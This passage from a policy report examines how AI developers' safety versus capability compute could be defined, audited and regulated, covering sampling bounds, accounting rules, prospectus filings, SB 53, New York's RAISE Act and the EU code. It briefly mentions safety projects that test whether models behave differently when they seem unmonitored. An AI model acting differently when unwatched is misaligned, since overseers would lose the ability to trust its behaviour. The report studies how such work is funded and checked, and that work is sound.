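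According to Casper and colleagues, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade group, recommended a narrower measure of training compute that leaves out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. They say that V3 had learned heavily from the outputs of a stronger DeepSeek model, and that the figure excluded the cost of training that model.

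The second principle excludes models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because their cost is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. Regulators might still count a resource that the same developer released within the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and report only the cost of finishing it.

Casper and colleagues would also let developers exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it does not make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. Without the exemption, a developer close to a legal threshold could stay under it by testing less.

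The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. The list of exemptions would in effect be a record of purely safety-related compute, though the rules have a different purpose. The record would be narrow, because Casper and colleagues count neither staff time nor day-to-day operations as development. Developers would also have a reason to claim as many exemptions as possible, much as aid donors have a reason to label as many projects as possible as climate-related.

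Casper and colleagues allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. A developer that pays to use another company's model often can't know how much compute its queries used, but it has an invoice. They therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can check the other. For example, data written by people costs a lot but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute. An auditor of safety work would also benefit from using both measures, since a safety team might move from paying human testers to running automated tests.

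The remaining principle is to revise the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. That suits a fast-changing technology, but developers would have to recalculate their earlier safety shares after each revision.

### Counting doubtful work as capability research

A limit on capability research needs a definition that companies can't easily evade. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for such a definition. First, restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still have that effect if companies change or re-describe their projects to avoid it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

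As Westover and Sheffield point out, a definition that counted everything an AI company does as capability research would pass all three. They propose a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety and serve customers. Serving customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The definition therefore leaves room for safety research, but it was not designed to measure how much of that research a company does.

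Larsen and Dean use a similar rule: they count compute as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. Under their rule, the developer in the invented ledger would add its $120 million of joint compute to the $450 million for capability, and the training run on human ratings would no longer count as safety work.

This is the safer mistake for pacing, because a limit fails if it leaves out work that speeds up AI progress. But the resulting figure is only a minimum for the amount of safety work, like Anthropic's 6 percent.

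The rule could also discourage useful research. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute and may use 200 for capability research. Its safety team proposes two projects of 50 units each. One tests whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that they are not being monitored. The other trains models to explain their reasoning more accurately, which makes them easier to supervise and better at programming. Only the second project counts towards the limit, so the first can use compute that would otherwise serve customers. Managers would have a strong reason to refuse the second, because it would take a quarter of the compute available for capability research.

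Someone who wants to slow AI progress might reply that the limit should work this way, because the second project does make models more capable. That is reasonable if the capability gain is large, but not if the company gives up a valuable safety project to prevent a trivial one. A separate line for joint work would help here as well. The limit could apply to capability and joint work together, while the public report showed how much of the total had a safety purpose.

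### What a sample of 30 projects can show

The random sample in each report is meant to catch capability research misclassified as non-capability work. Larsen and Dean suggest describing perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. On each draw, a project that used 10 percent of the non-capability compute is ten times as likely to be chosen as one that used 1 percent.

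Suppose an auditor examines all 30 and finds every one correctly classified. Some misclassified work may still have escaped by luck. If a share p of the compute in this category is misclassified, each draw has a probability of 1 − p of missing it, and 30 independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^30. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

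(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

From a sample of 30 projects, the auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 9.5 percent of the compute in the category was misclassified. In the example without pacing, non-capability research takes 4 percent of the company's compute, so the bound is only 0.38 percent of the total.

If the auditor finds one misclassified project among the 30, the bound rises to about 15 percent. The auditor would need a sample of 59 projects, all correctly classified, to bring it down to 5 percent, and 299 to reach 1 percent. Frequent reports help a great deal. A company that published 26 reports in a year would have 780 draws, and if all of them were correct, the bound on the average for the year would be about 0.4 percent.

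These figures assume that the auditor always recognises a misclassified project. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 30 clean results give a bound of 19 percent instead of 9.5 percent. A short description written by the company may not be enough to judge a project, so the auditor should also have the code and results. Someone other than the company should draw the sample.

Because the bound applies to compute, it barely limits the number of misclassified projects. If 200 small misclassified projects together use 4 percent of the category's compute, 30 draws have a 29 percent chance (0.96^30) of missing all of them.

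A sample of non-capability projects cannot reveal capability research that the company logged under serving customers, work on chips missing from the log, or safety research that the company counted as capability. To find that safety research, an auditor would have to draw a second sample from the capability category. If 3 of 30 projects in that sample were mainly safety research, the best estimate would be that safety research makes up 10 percent of the category, or 6.4 percent of all the company's compute, which is more than the entire non-capability category.

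AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. This works well when a few jobs use most of the compute, and an auditor could combine it with random sampling. For example, if the ten largest projects use 70 percent of the compute in a category, the auditor could check all ten and a random sample of 30 from the rest. If all 40 are classified correctly, at most 9.5 percent of the remaining 30 percent is misclassified, which is less than 3 percent of the category.

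### Committing to a share in advance

A reliable report would let a regulator or a company commit to a fixed safety share and show that it had kept that commitment. Gan asks how much would be lost if the regulator had to choose the share before knowing how well safety research works.

In Gan's model, the pace of AI progress depends on how much compute goes to capability research and on how capable current models are, because better models do research faster. Extra compute has diminishing returns. Gan uses an exponent of one-half as an example, so halving capability research's share of compute cuts the pace to 71 percent of its previous level. By the same formula, the cut from 66 to 20 percent in Larsen and Dean's example would reduce the pace to 55 percent. In their own rough estimate, a stricter limit of 15 percent starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period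 of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

The model includes two risks of catastrophe, one that builds up for every month that a dangerous AI model exists and one that comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both from then on. A fixed share of compute also supports more and more research, because compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. But under most readings of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, safety's share would shrink as the company grew.

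Gan tests early commitment by comparing fixed shares with the shares a regulator would have chosen after learning how safety research works. Gan judges each rule by its largest shortfall against that benchmark. Among the rules tested, the shortfall is small as long as safety work does not also advance capability. If it does, the shortfall can be much larger, because the side effects change what each share costs and therefore which shares the regulator can afford.

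An auditor might conclude from this that someone should find out how much of a company's safety work also improves its models before the company fixes its safety share for several years. The definitions above make this hard to measure because they group such work with ordinary capability research.

Audited totals would still help answer another of Gan's questions, whether to take the extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from customers is cheaper, but capability research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than about 64 percent of compute. In Larsen and Dean's example without pacing, capability research uses 71 percent of non-idle compute, so it would be the cheaper source. A regulator who relied on an understated figure for capability research could choose the more expensive source.

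### Objections and rival measures

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, would rather restrict which models a company may use internally than restrict how it divides its compute. Under a six-month lag, for example, a company could do AI research only with models at least six months old, or with ones no more capable than those. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply to Hubinger on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a limit on compute to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, though they might change their minds. Ideally they would combine the two, because the limit works immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits.

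With a lag, auditors would mainly check which model each job used, so they would have fewer arguments about what counts as safety research. They would still have to search for unrecorded compute. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research fails if the company can ignore it on unmonitored chips, and that auditors would therefore need a full account of compute in either case.

No developer seems to have replied directly to the plan for audited compute reports. Senior scientists at two developers have instead discussed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on such limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's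 loss curve. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version of Pachocki's idea would be good, but worse than other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure. The measure would also be no use for checking safety spending, because two developers could reach the same loss while one devotes 2 percent of its compute to safety and the other 20 percent.

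Lifland also objects that if only training runs were restricted, researchers would keep finding better methods, and progress could then jump when the company resumed training. Unlike a record of finished models, an audited compute report would show whether that research was continuing.

Others question whether developers should slow down yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy organisation, proposes first setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. The government would encourage a shift of resources to wider use of AI or to safety only if companies crossed those thresholds. IFP also wants a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with test sites and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Its emphasis on building these tools suggests that searching for hidden compute is not yet a routine audit task.

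Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht proposes developing better ones before policymakers rush to adopt a bad one. Compute reports have an advantage here because a government could use them under several versions of pacing.

The AI Futures Project wrote that the government could require its pacing measures today, but a commenter on its blog replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions how companies allocate compute. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which could take more time than the group thinks is available. Developers could begin publishing reports without a new law, just as Anthropic voluntarily released its July estimate.

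## Company filings, outside estimates and AI laws

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must disclose its finances in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

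Anthropic's filing gives outsiders much better figures for total compute costs than they had before. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The total doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, went to safety work.

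### How accounting rules group research costs

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for each period. The total includes researchers' pay, equipment, contracted services and a reasonable allocation of overhead. It excludes general administrative costs unless they clearly relate to research. The rules don't require a breakdown by purpose, so a company can report safety and capability work as a single number.

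Safety spending can also be split across several lines of the income statement. Routine testing during commercial production does not count as research under these rules. A deception test on an unreleased model would probably be a research cost, but classifiers that screen customers' conversations look more like a cost of serving customers. The salary of an employee who negotiates with regulators about safety would normally be an administrative cost.

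Suppose a developer spends $80 million on safety research, $30 million on classifiers and $10 million on policy staff. Its safety cost centre would show $120 million, but only $80 million of that would be in the research line. Dividing the full $120 million by the developer's research expense would overstate safety's share of research.

Compute prices cause another difficulty. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It said short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

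A developer might pay $2 per chip-hour under a long contract and $4 under a short one. A safety team's 1 million chip-hours would then cost $2 million under the first contract and $4 million under the second. The developer could double its reported spending on safety compute by moving the team's jobs to the more expensive chips, without doing any more safety work. Charging every research job the same average price per chip-hour would prevent this.

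The donation charge would need a rule too. If some of the matched gifts went to charities that work on AI safety, a developer might want to count them as safety spending. Reporting them on a separate line would be clearer, because they pay for work outside the company and don't show how it divides its own staff and chips.

### What a financial audit covers

An auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements as a whole, after testing the reported totals and often the controls behind them, such as who approves a cloud provider's invoices. The annual statements in a US prospectus need an audit, but the interim ones do not, and Anthropic's interim statements for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. The SEC does not confirm their accuracy either, and according to the prospectus cover, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

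The auditor's work mostly doesn't cover safety tags. If a developer retags $50 million of model training as SAFE-2.1, its research expense stays the same because both tags belong to the research line, so the auditor has no reason to object. If the developer instead retags $50 million of customer service costs as SAFE-2.1, research expense rises and the product looks more profitable than it is. The auditor should object to that, but would only need to establish that the work was not research.

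Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors. A $20 million error is 2 percent of the invented developer's $1 billion research budget but 25 percent of its $80 million direct safety cost. An auditor might reasonably tolerate the error in the research total, even though a reader interested in safety would want it corrected.

Large listed companies must also obtain an auditor's opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting, although a newly listed company doesn't need one until its second annual report. That opinion would cover the tagging system if the company used the same tags to separate research from other reported line items. This is a practical reason to keep safety tags in the main accounting system instead of in a spreadsheet run by the safety team.

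The banks that sell a company's shares usually ask its auditor for a "comfort letter" about figures elsewhere in the prospectus. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor can comment on a dollar amount, or a percentage calculated from dollar amounts, if it comes from accounting records covered by the company's financial controls. A safety cost centre's total could qualify, but a share of chip-hours would qualify only if the job log were subject to the same controls. The public does not normally see these letters, and the auditor would check the figure against the ledger, not whether the work was about safety.

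### The new rule on breaking down expenses

From 2027, a US accounting rule, Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2024-03, will require public companies to give more detail about their costs. According to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, the lines on the income statement itself will stay the same, and the extra detail will go in the notes. Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASBs New Public Company Expense Disclosures* lists the costs that companies must show within lines such as research. These costs include inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets, but not safety spending.

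According to Deloitte's *5.12 Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, the rule applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to interim periods in years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year would first publish the breakdown in its annual report for 2027, in early 2028. Quarterly breakdowns would follow that spring.

Suppose $100 million of the $150 million overhead in the invented ledger is pay, and the developer owns a third of its computing capacity.

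| Research expense under ASU 2024-03 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Employee pay (250 + 100) | 350 |
| Depreciation of the developer's own chips | 200 |
| Remainder, including rented compute | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 |

A reader would learn what the developer pays its research staff, but the same row covers people who test models for deception and people who make them better at programming. The table also does not give the $600 million total for compute, because the cost of rented chips is in the remainder, which the company has to describe in words but does not have to divide further.

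A rule on business segments could come closer to producing a safety figure. Since 2024, US public companies have had to disclose each segment's significant expenses if their top decision-maker regularly receives those figures as part of the segment's results. If a chief executive's monthly profit report included a large safety total, the company might have to publish it. A company that wants to keep the total private therefore has a reason to leave it out of that report.

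### Estimates without a ledger

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, has estimated how the developers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai divide their spending. For MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026, it used their listing documents. The percentages below are calculated from its dollar figures.

| Share of expenses, 2025 | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
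|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Epoch AI had to build the Anthropic column from press reports of the company's December 2025 projections. A projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implied $9.7 billion of expenses. Reported training costs were $4.1 billion. At a gross margin of 40 percent, serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Staff and everything else made up the remaining $2.9 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

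The draft prospectus later provided a partial check. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump*, reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. If revenue was close to the projected $4.5 billion, expenses were at least $12.5 billion, and $4.1 billion of research compute would be no more than 33 percent of them. Part of the difference arises because the projected loss excluded depreciation, while an operating loss includes it. Still, an outside estimate made within weeks of the year's end was well below the total the company later reported.

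An outsider can use these figures to roughly estimate Anthropic's spending on safety compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown, research accounted for 60 percent of compute spending ($4.1 billion of $6.8 billion). If that share also held in the first half of 2026, research accounted for about $5.4 billion of the $8.945 billion. Anthropic estimated that safety used 6 percent of its research compute in one week in July. At that rate, safety compute would come to about $320 million for the half-year.

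That result gives a sense of scale, but it can't be used to check Anthropic's figure, because the only input that concerns safety came from Anthropic. If the true safety share had been 3 percent, the half-year figure would be $160 million, but the financial totals used here would be the same. The result also assumes that the July week was typical, that the 2025 split still applied and that safety jobs ran at average prices. It leaves out staff and dual-use work.

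Even audited accounts can fail to show how much a company spends on safety. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which became public through Ed Zitron's reporting. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. An auditor could use Microsoft's invoices to test whether OpenAI's job log was complete, but the payments do not show how much of the compute went to the Superalignment team's successors or to anyone else.

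Researchers can count safety publications without access to company accounts. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches.

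These counts can show which safety topics a company publishes on, and anyone can read the papers and dispute how they were classified. They are a poor measure of spending because a paper can cost a few thousand dollars or many millions. The project in which Claude agents supervised a stronger model used about $18,000 of compute and the joint training run in the invented ledger cost $120 million, but each could produce one paper. As AI agents make papers cheaper to write, the count may also rise much faster than the effort behind it.

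The counts also miss safety research that companies keep confidential, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that spent heavily on such work could look less committed to safety than one that published many small studies.

### Securities law and public benefit reports

Investors could sue more easily over a false safety figure in a prospectus than over one in a blog post. Those who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a blog post, they would generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

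This liability also covers statements outside the accounts. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a warning to its November amendment that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A safety share published in the same filing would be subject to the same rules. But a misstatement is material only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and a court might decide that investors do not care whether safety received 6 percent of research compute or 4 percent.

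Investors may also prefer a lower figure for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the company's filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, a developer could have reason to emphasise safety spending to the public and minimise it to shareholders. An auditor could compare what the developer publishes for each audience. Any difference should come from a stated rule, such as one on whether joint work counts as safety spending.

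Anthropic could also include the figure in the report it must give shareholders as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that purpose, and to include factual information based on standards the board has chosen.

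A board could choose safety spending as one of those standards and define it in the report. The law does not require that choice, and it leaves any requirement for an outside check or publication to the company's charter or bylaws. A developer that wanted a binding commitment could put all three requirements in its charter, which is harder to change than a policy on its website.

### California's SB 53

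California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover topics including testing, security and internal governance, but it does not have to state how much money, staff or compute the developer devotes to them.

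The law could still apply to a spending figure that a developer chose to publish. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that said it used 20 percent of its compute to prevent catastrophes, knowing the figure was 2 percent, would probably be breaking the law. A company that reached 20 percent by counting all joint training runs might have a defence, particularly if it had published its counting rule.

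A developer could also write a minimum amount of safety compute into its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so missing the minimum could be a violation. Such a commitment would have given OpenAI's 2023 pledge some of the legal force it lacked. However, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company about to miss its minimum could lower it first.

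The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so damage to a company's reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

SB 53 also protects employees who report violations if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. This protection might have helped the researchers who told Fortune about their compute shortage. An accountant who noticed false safety tags might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

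### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but does not require a spending figure. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

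An earlier version of the bill, which legislators passed in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training the most advanced models. Under that test, regulators would have needed an agreed way to count abandoned runs and shared costs, the problem that Casper and colleagues tried to solve. The amendments replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold like California's. Revenue is much easier to verify, but the change removed a reason for developers to keep auditable records of training costs.

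The act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Financial regulators are used to examining ledgers, so this office may be better placed than most to ask for cost records. It would need authority to do so under the act or its regulations.

### The EU code of practice

The EU comes closest to regulating safety resources directly. Developers can follow its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires companies that sign to give the people responsible for managing severe risks resources "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the companies' models. The code lists these resources as staff, money, information and compute, and requires senior management to oversee how the company allocates them.

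The code sets no minimum and does not require companies to publish an amount. Depending on the dangers its models pose, a signatory could comply while devoting 2 percent of its compute to safety, or fail to comply while devoting 20 percent. This is sensible as risk management, because meeting a fixed percentage would not show that the work was sufficient. But an accountant would need much more specific criteria to give an opinion on whether the resources were "appropriate".

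A cost centre would still help a company show what it had allocated. The European Commission can ask developers for information to check that they comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Suppose a safety team asked for 5 million chip-hours to test a model and received 1 million. The Commission could ask for the refused requests, the minutes of the management meeting and the job log, and judge whether the tests were adequate.

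The possible fines are also much larger than in the US states. They can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 3 percent of which is about $1 billion. A developer that sent the Commission a safety figure would therefore have a strong reason to check its tags first, even if the public never saw the figure.
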